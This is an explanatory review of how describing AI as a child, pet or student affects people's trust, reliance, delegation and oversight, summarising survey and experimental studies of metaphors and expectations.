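# Childlike framings of AI and their effect on trust and oversight

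## What a childlike framing is and how it could change oversight

A childlike framing presents an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a child, a pet or a student. A manufacturer does this by giving a home robot a round face, an engineer by speaking of "teaching" a model, and a user by telling a friend that a chatbot is like a toddler. The framing doesn't change the software, but it may change how much work people give the system, which files and accounts they let it access, and how closely they check its output.

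A childlike framing could strengthen or weaken oversight. Someone who expects little of a "toddler" may look harder for mistakes, or may be so pleasantly surprised by a decent answer that they stop looking. People may assume that a system that seems innocent can't do serious damage. They may also excuse its mistakes as a stage of learning and blame whoever is supposed to be raising it. The evidence is uneven, largely because researchers have more often asked people whether they like or trust a system than observed whether they check it.

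### Four forms of the framing

The simplest childlike framing is a verbal comparison. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) use the term "conceptual metaphor" for a short description that suggests what a system can do and what it intends. One of the metaphors they attached to a travel-planning chatbot was "toddler", which they say suggests an agent that can hold a conversation and understand some, but not all, of what people tell it. In *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Ranjay Krishna words the comparison as "this agent is like a toddler".

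Appearance alone can also make an AI seem childlike. A small robot with a large head and big eyes has the infant features that psychologists call baby schema, which prompt affection and care. Voice and persona can also create a childlike framing. Microsoft used teenage slang to advertise its chatbot Tay as an "AI that's got no chill", and a high-pitched voice would have a similar effect in a spoken assistant.

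In the last form, people describe themselves as "raising", "teaching" or "training" the system. One respondent to a large American survey compared AI to training a dog to do tricks, with rewards for doing well (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025, *From tools to thieves*). This form is the hardest to spot because "training" is also the technical term for using data to adjust a model's numerical parameters. An engineer may use the word without thinking of dogs or schools, but a listener may still make the comparison.

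*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes describing AI as human-like from designing it to seem human-like. Journalists, politicians and copy-editors can all spread a description. Design features such as a face or a voice come from the maker, and users encounter them every time they use the system.

### Child, pet and student

The three comparisons have different implications, and lumping them together hides most of what matters for oversight.

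A child starts with little ability and gains a great deal over time. One of Cheng and colleagues' respondents wrote that AI "absorbs and learns from those around it" and in time does and creates things on its own. Another said it was "happy to provide output" and proud of it. The childlike framing therefore implies good intent and open-ended growth. It also implies a parent's authority, which is broad but temporary, since parents expect to loosen their control as the child grows up.

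A pet also has limited ability, but nobody expects it to grow into an equal, and its owner stays in charge for life. Its intent is less certain than a child's. The same survey includes comparisons of AI to a "tame wolf" with the potential to be dangerous and to a dog that is gentle and loving but "may suddenly bite". The pet comparison therefore allows for restraining the AI in a way that the child comparison does not.

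The student is the most able of the three roles. Khadpe and colleagues collected 50 ratings of each AI description on a five-point scale. For competence, "young student" scored 2.72 and "recent graduate" 3.42. "Middle schooler" scored lower than "young student", and "toddler" scored lower still. A student means well enough and expects to improve through correction. The teacher has authority over one subject for one term, and exercises much of it by marking work. This is the only one of the three relationships in which checking output is routine.

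Youth does not guarantee a friendly impression either. The toddler scored 3.36 for warmth and the young student 3.23, but an "inexperienced teenager" scored only 2.65. These ratings do not cover growth or authority. The contrast drawn here between parent, owner and teacher is based on what those roles involve in everyday life, and the researchers did not test it.

### Trust, reliance, delegation and oversight

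People use "trust" loosely for at least four things. Trust in the strict sense is a willingness to depend on something whose behaviour one cannot fully check. The most widely used definition, from management research, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude that "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, which is a behaviour.

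Reliance is whether people accept, change or ignore a system's output. Delegation is giving the system tasks, access or authority to act, such as permission to send email or make payments. Oversight is checking the system's work, limiting what it can do, and stepping in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is deliberate. Somebody has to be given the job, know enough to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. Without that power, people are responsible for preventing harm but have only the illusion of control.

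Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a firm buys an AI agent to process invoices. The bookkeeper distrusts it but accepts its entries because the accounts close tonight. Her manager trusts it but keeps it away from the bank account. A year later, the firm lets it pay suppliers and has an auditor check every payment. The bookkeeper's situation is common enough that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, warn against inferring reliance from trust, because people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other reasons for relying on a system, including saving time and reducing workload. Lee and See describe the reverse, in which operators trust an automated system but do not use it because switching it on takes more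 effort than it saves.

Oversight also happens at several levels. Gaube and colleagues give an example from medicine, where a radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. A cute name on the screen might make the radiologist less careful but not affect the designer, who may never see it.

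Trust still matters for oversight because, as Mayer and colleagues mention in passing, it has to replace supervision where managers cannot practically watch their employees. The same applies to software that does more than anyone can review. A rise in trust is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that people are checking less.

### Calibrated trust and automation bias

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust in an AI agent must also match how safe it is, since a capable system can still do damage.

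*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from research on automation, that trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A childlike feature such as a round face raises or lowers trust without changing the system, so the resulting level of trust can be right only by luck. A label such as "student" can do better if a developer uses it to convey something true, for instance that the system makes frequent errors and needs its work checked. Even then, the label covers all of the system's functions, whereas Lee and See's ideal is trust that varies by function.

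Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of this tendency, which the European Commission's *Article 14* text describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the product, so the figures show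 how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how a particular tool performs in a hospital.

Those radiologists had seen a system that looked expert. Much of the published worry about human-like language is also about flattering labels. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects to calling an AI agent a "senior reviewer" of scientific papers, and warns that people may accept the output of an AI "scientist" without enough scrutiny. The overview also says that the link between human-like framing and trust "is not straightforward". A childlike framing is a good example, because it makes the system seem both more human and less expert.

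### Two ways of dividing trust

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three beliefs about the other party. Ability is skill in a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and serious doubt about any of them can undermine trust. In an example of theirs that fits this subject rather well, a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability may tell the wrong people the wrong things and harm a protégé's career.

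Social psychologists use a coarser division into warmth, the impression that someone means well, and competence, the impression that they are able. Khadpe and colleagues took these two dimensions from the Stereotype Content Model, a theory of how people judge one another, and classed "toddler" as high in warmth and low in competence. Competence corresponds roughly to ability and warmth to benevolence, but integrity has no clear counterpart. This omission matters for children because adults do not usually doubt a small child's goodwill, yet few would count on one to keep a rule unsupervised.

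For automation, Lee and See translate benevolence into *purpose*, meaning why the designers built the system and whether it is doing the job they built it for. Big eyes are not evidence of either. If people infer goodwill from a face, they are judging the designers' intentions by the machine's looks.

A childlike framing tends to lower people's trust in an AI's ability and raise their trust in its benevolence. Whether they then check the AI more or less should depend on what they are worried about.

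### An illustration: when is checking worth the trouble?

The following numbers are invented, to show the logic. Let *p* be the chance, as a person believes it, that a piece of work contains a fault. Let *d* be the chance that a check catches the fault, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. A person who weighs these up checks when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

People do not actually do this calculation, but Raees and Papangelis cite research in which they weigh the effort of thinking against its likely benefit, and rely on AI less when a correct answer is worth more to them. In both cases below, a check costs $10 and catches 80% of faults.

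| What could go wrong | Loss | Believed chance without the framing | Value of a check | Believed chance with the framing | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | $500 | 2% | $8 | 5% | $20 |
| Harmful action | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $40 | 1 in 10,000 | $4 |

A childlike framing can increase checking for honest errors while weakening safeguards against harmful actions. If a check for errors is worth $8 and costs $10, a sensible person skips it. Calling the system a "student" raises the believed chance of a mistake to 5% and the value of the check to $20, so the person starts checking. But the framing also makes the system seem innocent, so the believed chance of a harmful action, such as deleting records or sending money to the wrong account, falls to a tenth of what it was. A safeguard worth $40 now looks worth $4, and the person drops it.

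Dropping the safeguard is the more expensive mistake. If the original beliefs were accurate, the unnecessary proofreading loses $2 each time, because it costs $10 and saves $8. Dropping the safeguard saves $10 but gives up $40 of protection, a net loss of $30 each time.

The result depends on the two checks being separate. If a single $10 check caught both kinds of fault, it would be worth $48 without the framing and $24 with it, so the person would keep checking. In practice the checks are often separate, because reading a draft for mistakes is a different job from going through an agent's permissions and activity logs. A framing could also change the other terms. Presumed harmlessness, for example, includes the belief that the system *could not* do much damage, which lowers *L* as well as *p*.

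### What studies measure

A study can therefore find a large effect of childlike framing without settling how it affects oversight. The measures researchers use provide evidence ranging roughly from weak to strong.

Liking is the weakest evidence of a change in oversight, because people may adore a robot and still keep it in a locked room. Stated trust is somewhat stronger evidence, but it is still only a questionnaire answer. Inie and colleagues asked 954 people which of two fictional products they would trust more, one with a human-like description and one without. In the first of their two studies, when participants imagined themselves as users, they chose the human-like version 1,292 times and the plain version 1,252 times, which is not a significant difference. Because the products were fictional, participants could not rely on them or check them. The descriptions were also human-like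 in general, not specifically childlike.

Willingness to adopt comes next, because it at least concerns a future action. Khadpe and colleagues asked participants how willing and how likely they were to keep using the chatbot. Their answers don't show how much they would check it, since someone can intend to use a system every day and still check it every time.

Whether people follow a system's advice is evidence of their behaviour rather than their opinions. A common measure is weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate toward the system's. Someone who guesses 100, sees the advice 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends treating this as a measure of reliance, not as a more objective measure of trust. Following good advice is sensible, so a high weight may reflect either carelessness or good judgement.

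Counting how many errors people catch removes that ambiguity, provided the researchers know which outputs are wrong. The mammogram experiment did this, as do the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review that record how often people kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Laboratory conditions still differ from the workplace, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven simulated the AI.

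The access people give a system, such as a password, payment authority or the right to act without approval, is the strongest evidence of how a childlike framing affects oversight, when a study or real case records it. Granting access has consequences, and how much people grant limits the damage a missed error can do. Access alone doesn't show whether anyone is watching the logs, but it is still better evidence than the errors people catch, because catching errors in output bears mostly on honest mistakes. The risk of a system seeming innocent lies mostly in what people let it access.

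## How common the comparison is in public and in the press

In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, which is the main evidence on this question, about one in twenty Americans compared AI to a child or an animal. The researchers also found that the child comparison was becoming more common. Most people who made it were thinking of growth, and few meant that AI can't do much.

### What Americans said AI is like

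Cheng and colleagues recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They gathered twelve months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024, from roughly 1,000 people a month. Each participant read that some people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts like AI, and then completed the sentence "AI is like ...". The researchers discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, and the final set contained 11,790.

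To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software grouped about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 broader metaphors. They then assigned each remaining answer to the closest metaphor if it was similar enough.

"Tool" and "brain" were the most common metaphors, at 10% each, followed by "search engine" at 9%. "Child" made up 4% (419 answers) and "animal", which includes pets, 2% (210 answers). The 20 metaphors include "teacher", at 3%, but not "student".

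The boundaries between the groups are rough. One respondent's comparison of AI to WALL-E, the film robot who tries very hard to do the right thing, is under "robot", while a comparison to a "really smart stoner kid" who has amazing ideas is under "teacher". "Animal" covers both dogs, which people train, and parrots, which repeat words without understanding them.

The share of "child" answers rose over the twelve months. The correlation between month and share, which measures how steady the rise was but not how large, was 0.64 in the results table and 0.60 in the text. A perfectly steady rise would have a correlation of 1. The share of "animal" answers had no significant trend.

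Both comparisons were more common among people aged 18 to 37 than among older people. The paper describes its sample as nationally representative, but in most months people aged 65 and over made up less than 3% of it, far below their share of American adults. The survey may therefore overstate how common the child comparison is.

One respondent called AI a toddler that is "still very young however it will grow older". Another imagined a mother whose child grows up to be president. A third described "a kid with a really good memory" who repeats everything back, right or wrong, and only this comparison gives a reason to check the output.

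One respondent who compared AI to a dog described a fairly careful way to delegate tasks and extend trust. They would train the dog on one task until it succeeded 100 times out of 100, and only then ask for something different and trust it more.

### How the researchers scored the answers

Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit best in place of "AI":

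*A* = log( *P*(he or she) / *P*(it) ).

They counted an answer as human-like if *A* was above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts, because "He is a teacher" is much more probable than "It is a teacher".

To score warmth, they took words that earlier research had linked to high or low warmth, averaged the embeddings of the warm words, and subtracted the average for the cold words. This gives a direction running from cold to warm. An answer's score is how closely its embedding points in that direction, from −1 to 1. They scored competence the same way.

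The method scores some single answers wrongly, such as "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. The scores are therefore more useful as averages over hundreds of answers.

On average, "child" scored above zero for both warmth and competence, and it was the eighth warmest of the 20 metaphors. Khadpe and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated "toddler" as low in competence, but they were judging a label that researchers had given them. Cheng and colleagues' respondents chose the comparison themselves, and often used it to describe learning and growth. A childlike framing can thus raise people's expectations of what a system will become without much lowering their expectations of what it does now.

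Across all the answers from Americans, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The child comparison was too rare to explain much of this change. "Friend", "assistant" and "teacher" were also becoming more common, while "computer", "search engine" and "synthesizer" (something that combines existing material) were declining. The percentages for warmth and competence should be read with some caution, because on a scale that runs through zero, a small change produces a large percentage if the starting value is close to zero.

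### Which comparisons go with trust

After giving their metaphor, participants answered three questions about trust, rating on a five-point scale whether AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. These correspond to ability, benevolence and integrity, the three beliefs in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust. Five more questions measured willingness to adopt AI, such as how willing people were to depend on its decisions or to share information about themselves so that it could do tasks for them. Some of these come close to measuring delegation, but they record only what people said they would do, and the survey did not measure oversight.

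The researchers then tested what predicted the answers, adding predictors in three steps. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in stated trust. Adding the 20 metaphors brought this to 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness brought it to 21% (adjusted *r*²). For willingness to adopt, the full model explained 18%. Frequent use of AI was the strongest predictor of trust, followed closely by warmth and competence, while human-likeness was a much weaker predictor.

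According to the appendix, people who compared AI to a child scored 0.17 points lower on trust, a statistically significant difference. The difference was larger for "thief" (−0.60). "Child" had no significant link with willingness to adopt AI (−0.06). The appendix has no coefficient for "animal", so the survey does not show whether people who compare AI to a pet trust it more or less than others.

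The figure of −0.17 comes from the full model, which holds warmth and competence constant. It means that people who think of AI as a child trusted it a little less than people whose metaphors were equally warm and competent. It does not mean that they trust AI less overall. "Child" is a fairly warm comparison, and warmth goes with higher trust, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

People who called AI a child expressed slightly less trust in it but were about as willing as others to rely on it and give it their data. This matters for oversight because, if behaviour follows the same pattern, a childlike framing could make people sound more cautious without reducing how much they rely on AI or how much data they share with it.

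These findings are correlational, so a low opinion of AI could lead someone to call it a child just as easily as the reverse. Answering the metaphor question first may also have influenced the answers about trust, as the authors acknowledge. Because the survey ended in August 2024, it cannot show whether the child comparison kept spreading as people became used to AI.

### Babies in the news

The survey doesn't trace where people picked up their comparisons, but news coverage is an obvious candidate. It uses the idea in two quite different ways. "AI is in its infancy" is a stock phrase for any young technology, while "this AI learns like a baby" is a claim about how a particular system acquires its abilities. Neither describes how much damage a product could do, and readers who remember only the comparison to a baby can easily miss that a technology "in its infancy" may already be running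 in hospitals and banks. The respondent who called AI "still very young" might have meant the field, the software or both.

Critics of AI coverage have worried about other clichés too. AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025) describes a workshop in Barcelona at which Tania Duarte presented Better Images of AI, a project that provides alternative illustrations. The images she criticized included glowing brains, cyborgs and the Terminator, which make AI look more powerful than it is, whereas a picture of a baby would make it look less powerful.

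A striking comparison can be rare. AIhub lists "thief" among the three predominant metaphors in Cheng and colleagues' survey, each at about 10%, but in the paper it accounts for 0.5% of answers. Someone relying on memorable headlines could similarly overestimate how often people call AI a baby.

In another talk at the workshop, Anuj Gupta argued that people who think of AI as a "helper" assume it is unbiased and are less inclined to check what it tells them, whereas "parrot" makes them more critical. He and three colleagues collected metaphors from news, blogs, research and conversations, and wrote about how each one affected their own thinking. The claim is plausible, but it rests on four academics' reflections, and no one measured how much people checked. "Child" would be hard to place on their scale because it is friendly like "helper" but also implies mistakes, like "parrot".

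### Can a metaphor change what people want done?

A common metaphor matters little for policy unless it changes people's decisions. In a well-known study, *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with the same statistics in both versions. Asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms such as better education. Most students said the statistics had influenced their answer, and only 3% named the metaphor.

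In further experiments, the pair found that a single word was enough to have an effect if it came in the first sentence. Placing the same word in the last sentence had no effect, and neither did asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a version without either word. The pair concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret the information that follows.

One of these experiments is the most relevant to oversight because it tested what people chose to investigate. Participants picked one of four issues to look into before making a recommendation, and those who had read about crime described as a beast were nearly twice as likely to choose the police or the prisons. A firm that introduces an AI agent as a "young learner" might similarly lead its staff to look into how the agent was taught and neglect to check which accounts it can access. This is only a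 conjecture, since the experiment didn't involve AI.

Other researchers then failed to find the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed up a second set of crime experiments by the same pair, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). Participants in those experiments had chosen from a list of policies. Steen and his colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", and also tested a text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have reinforced either metaphor. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, the metaphor made no significant difference. The first three were too small to rule out a small effect, so the team included 1,026 people in the fourth and still found no significant effect. In the two experiments that asked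 for opinions beforehand, participants moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the problem lay in one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 242 people to rate it from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). The average was 37, down from 59 in an earlier and much smaller sample. They therefore counted it as reform, and combined part of the data from the large 2014 experiment with a new experiment of their own. The effect reappeared at about four percentage points. Under the old classification, the combined data had shown the opposite effect, with "virus" readers favouring enforcement more.

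The new ratings justify the change, but a result that reverses when one answer is reclassified is weak evidence. Their last experiment is more convincing because it removed the ambiguous policy and offered a choice between more street patrols and school reform. People who had read about a beast chose patrols more often, by nearly eight points, though the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.039).

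The following results show the percentage who chose enforcement in each version. In the third and fourth rows, participants were choosing what to investigate.

| Experiment | People compared | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, what to investigate, word at the start | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, what to investigate, word at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
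| 2014, large follow-up, first choice of policy | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, combined data with the new classification | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| 2015, patrols or school reform | 521 | 61% | 53% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to using "problem" as a neutral comparison. People rated how severe each word made crime seem, and "problem" scored 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus".

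A metaphor can probably shift policy views, but only by a few percentage points and not reliably. In 2011, the effect was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 paper, the effect was an estimated five to seven points, smaller than the partisan gap, with Republicans 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement.

The effect could be larger for AI than for crime. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors influence people only when they need the comparison to understand the subject. Most people already have a clear idea of crime, but many have only a vague one of how an AI system works. Some writers argue that society should raise AI as it would a child, and an audience with no other picture of the technology might naturally choose guidance over restrictions. People who had just heard AI called a tame wolf might instead ask how it is contained.

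*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether human-like wording changes people's views on AI. Participants state their views, read material describing an AI system in either human-like or plain language, and then state their views again. A separate group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that the experiment can detect a change in views. If even those articles changed nothing, a lack of effect from the human-like wording would mean little, because one reading session might be too short to change anyone's views. The experiment uses human-like wording in general rather than childlike wording, and it measures opinions rather than how people check AI systems.

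## Low expectations and the judgement of the same performance

A metaphor can change people's opinion of a product they have just used more than it changes their views on crime policy, which may shift by only a few percentage points. In the best-known experiment, people who expected a chatbot to be like a toddler were keener to go on using it than people who expected it to be like a professional, although both groups got the same service. In studies of whether people accept a particular answer from an AI, low expectations mostly made people more sceptical.

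### One travel bot, several descriptions

Khadpe and colleagues wanted to change what people expected of a bot without changing the bot. They hired five customer-support workers to play the AI, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The workers looked up hotels and flights in a database the researchers had built, replied in a neutral tone, and said they didn't have the information if a question went beyond the database. The workers did not know which description each participant had read.

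The participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs. Each planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and chose a hotel and two flights. Beforehand, four groups read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, with a different metaphor for each group. A fifth group read no metaphor.

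These four metaphors cover every combination of high and low warmth and competence. On Khadpe and colleagues' five-point scales, "toddler" scored 1.54 for competence and "trained professional" 4.05, but their warmth scores were similar (3.36 and 3.62). Comparing these two therefore comes close to isolating the effect of low expectations.

The first study had 140 participants, after the researchers removed 13 who suspected that they were talking to a human. Before the chat, participants who had read a low-competence metaphor (toddler or teenager) expected a usability of 2.41 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for those given no metaphor and 3.10 for those given a high-competence one (professional or executive). The low-competence metaphors lowered expectations much more than the high-competence ones raised them.

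After the chat, the order reversed. The low-competence groups rated the bot's usability higher than the high-competence groups did (4.02 against 3.58). They also had a stronger intention to adopt the bot or keep using it (4.25 against 3.42), and said they would be more likely to cooperate with it and help it (4.39 against 3.69).

These are all questionnaire answers about usability and willingness to adopt. One of the four usability questions was whether people had spent too much time correcting things, but the answers measure how they felt about the effort, not how many mistakes they looked for.

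The researchers sorted the words in the conversations into categories, such as emotional or causal words, and found no significant differences between the groups. But people who expected a warm bot wrote more (101 words against 82), chatted for about four minutes longer, and tended to ask more questions about things like checked luggage and hotel amenities. This shows interest in what the bot could do, but the researchers did not record whether anyone checked its answers.

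### Contrast and assimilation

Expectations could influence a judgement in two opposite ways. In a contrast effect, people judge a performance by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. In an assimilation effect, they judge it as closer to their expectations than it was. A simple way to write the difference is

contrast: *R* = *P* + *k*(*P* − *E*)

assimilation: *R* = *P* − *k*(*P* − *E*)

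where *R* is the rating, *P* the actual performance, *E* the expected performance, and *k* a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the effect. Suppose a bot performs at level 4 and *k* is 0.25. Someone who expected a 2 gives it 4.5 under contrast and 3.5 under assimilation. Someone who expected a 5 gives it 3.75 under contrast and 4.25 under assimilation. Low expectations therefore help the bot in the first case and hurt it in the second.

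Both outcomes were plausible before the experiment. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work by Raita and Oulasvirta that found assimilation: people rated an interactive system higher if they had first read a positive review of it. But users of voice assistants such as Alexa reported disappointment when a hidden joke command raised their hopes and they then ran into the system's limits.

The competence results fit a contrast effect, but it is less clear that anyone was disappointed. On average, the bot exceeded expectations even in the high-competence groups, where usability ratings rose from 3.10 to 3.58. Ratings rose more in the low-competence groups, from 2.41 to 4.02.

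For warmth, the results only partly fit assimilation. People who had read a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), as assimilation predicts. But the metaphor's warmth had no significant effect on intention to adopt the bot, and people who had expected a cold bot afterwards rated it almost as warm as the others did (3.50 against 3.64).

The difference may arise because users could observe the bot's competence more directly than its warmth. A travel bot either finds a hotel with breakfast or doesn't, so users could compare its performance with what they had expected. The neutral replies revealed much less about warmth, so first impressions could influence that judgement more. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, good work should soon correct the impression that a "toddler" is incompetent, but the impression that it means well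 could last much longer, because everyday tasks seldom provide evidence about its intentions.

### Only "toddler" had a clear advantage

In the second study, the researchers compared five warm metaphors that ranged from low to high competence, with 20 people for each. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". The score for "toddler" was statistically significantly higher than each of the other three. No other difference was significant, including the one between "toddler" and the fifth metaphor, "middle schooler".

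"Middle schooler" had the lowest score of all for desire to cooperate, at 3.52, compared with 4.50 for "toddler" and 3.87 for "trained professional". A consistent contrast effect would have produced a different pattern, because the bot should also have pleasantly surprised people who expected a middle schooler. That description had a competence rating of only 2.10, while people who read no metaphor judged the bot to be about as competent as a recent graduate.

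Khadpe and colleagues conclude that only an extreme gap between expectation and performance brings a substantial benefit. People may also have just found it funny to call a travel agent a "toddler". Either way, a company that calls its AI a "student" has little reason to expect the same benefit.

The third study shows the drawback of a childlike label. Eighty new participants read one of the original four descriptions and said how interested they were in trying the system, without using it. High-competence metaphors scored 2.95 and low-competence ones 1.5. "Toddler", the label that did best after use, scored only 1.63, compared with 3.35 for "trained professional".

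The same participants said how likely they were to cooperate with the system and to tolerate its errors. The combined score was 1.65 for "toddler" and 3.40 for "trained professional". This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion from the first study that users are more tolerant of gaps in a low-competence system's knowledge. They had inferred that tolerance from higher ratings after use. Here they asked about errors directly, but only before use, and the answers made up only half of the combined score.

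Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers who want to attract and satisfy users should advertise a competent system, then lower expectations once people start using it. A bot could be a "professional" in the advertisement and then introduce itself as a "professional trainee", or say that it is still learning. This may well increase adoption, but the designer would be choosing each label for its effect on users rather than for its accuracy.

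Many people also have no choice about which AI they use. If an employer installs an AI described as a "toddler" on everyone's computer, initial reluctance is less likely to keep staff from using it, and a pleasant surprise afterwards could matter more to how they judge it.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The groups were small. The researchers calculated that 25 people per group would be enough to detect a very small effect (*f* = 0.05), but that would take thousands of participants. A study of this size can reliably detect only fairly large effects, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Some of the statistics are also wrong. For example, those for the third study imply about 104 participants instead of 80.

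The situation was also unusually favourable to the bot. Each chat lasted no more than 20 minutes, the "AI" had the skill of a trained human, and nobody's trip went wrong. Khadpe and colleagues say that future work should test less competent systems, failed tasks and the effect on trustworthiness. A "toddler" that booked the wrong flight might lose its advantage, or people might not mind the mistake.

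The researchers also looked for the same pattern in real products. They asked 50 people to rate the descriptions of five social chatbots, including Tay, and compared the ratings with how the public had treated each one. Woebot and Replika, which had warm descriptions, were fairly successful. Mitsuku's makers called it "the world's best conversational chatbot", and up to 30% of the messages it received were antisocial. A comparison of five chatbots that differ in many other ways can't show that the descriptions were responsible, and the researchers warn against that conclusion.

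### A newer experiment with real language models

In a more recent experiment, low expectations did not lead to higher ratings. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page with the model's supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third read about a stronger model than the one they were given ("oversold"), and the rest read about a weaker one ("undersold").

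Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before starting, oversold participants rated their model's usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, and undersold participants rated theirs at 3.96. The average intelligence ratings were 5.46 and 4.79 on a seven-point scale.

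After the tasks, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised them. The gap narrowed but did not close, whereas in the travel experiment the low-expectation groups overtook the others. Nobody could be oversold on the strongest model or undersold on the weakest, so undersold participants had better models on average, yet they still rated them lower than oversold participants rated theirs.

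People's ratings improved more if the model had exceeded their expectations, and if they had become more confident in working with it. The quality of what they produced did not predict how much their ratings changed. But the surprise was too small to reverse the original difference, so the final ratings look more like assimilation than contrast.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. "Toddler" sets a far lower expectation than the name of an older language model, and in the second travel study only "toddler" had a clear advantage. A fluent travel bot may also have seemed more impressive in 2020 than a fluent language model does now. For ordinary product descriptions, Morabito and colleagues' experiment is the better guide because it used real AI systems. But it did not include a childlike label, so it can't show whether calling a current model a toddler would still have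 the effect it had in 2020.

### Accepting a particular answer

The ratings above concern the system as a whole. What people do with a single answer matters more for oversight, and the evidence on this is more consistent.

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, studied 42 computer science students practising for job interviews. Each student answered 13 questions in a mock interview. Some days later, they saw ratings, from 0 to 100, of how concise and how anxious their answers had been. The students believed the ratings came from an AI, but trained researchers had worked them out by hand.

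Half the students read that the AI was "basic" and that a graduate student had built it with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The others read that it was an "advanced" neural network that Meta had developed and trained on 63 million news articles. The students had rated six of their answers before reading the description, and later rated them again while seeing the AI's scores, so the researchers could see how far the AI had changed their minds.

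Students whose AI was described as "advanced" moved their ratings closer to its scores than students whose AI was described as "basic" (*p* = 0.004). They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it. They did not report significantly more trust in the system (*p* = 0.269), but with only 21 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

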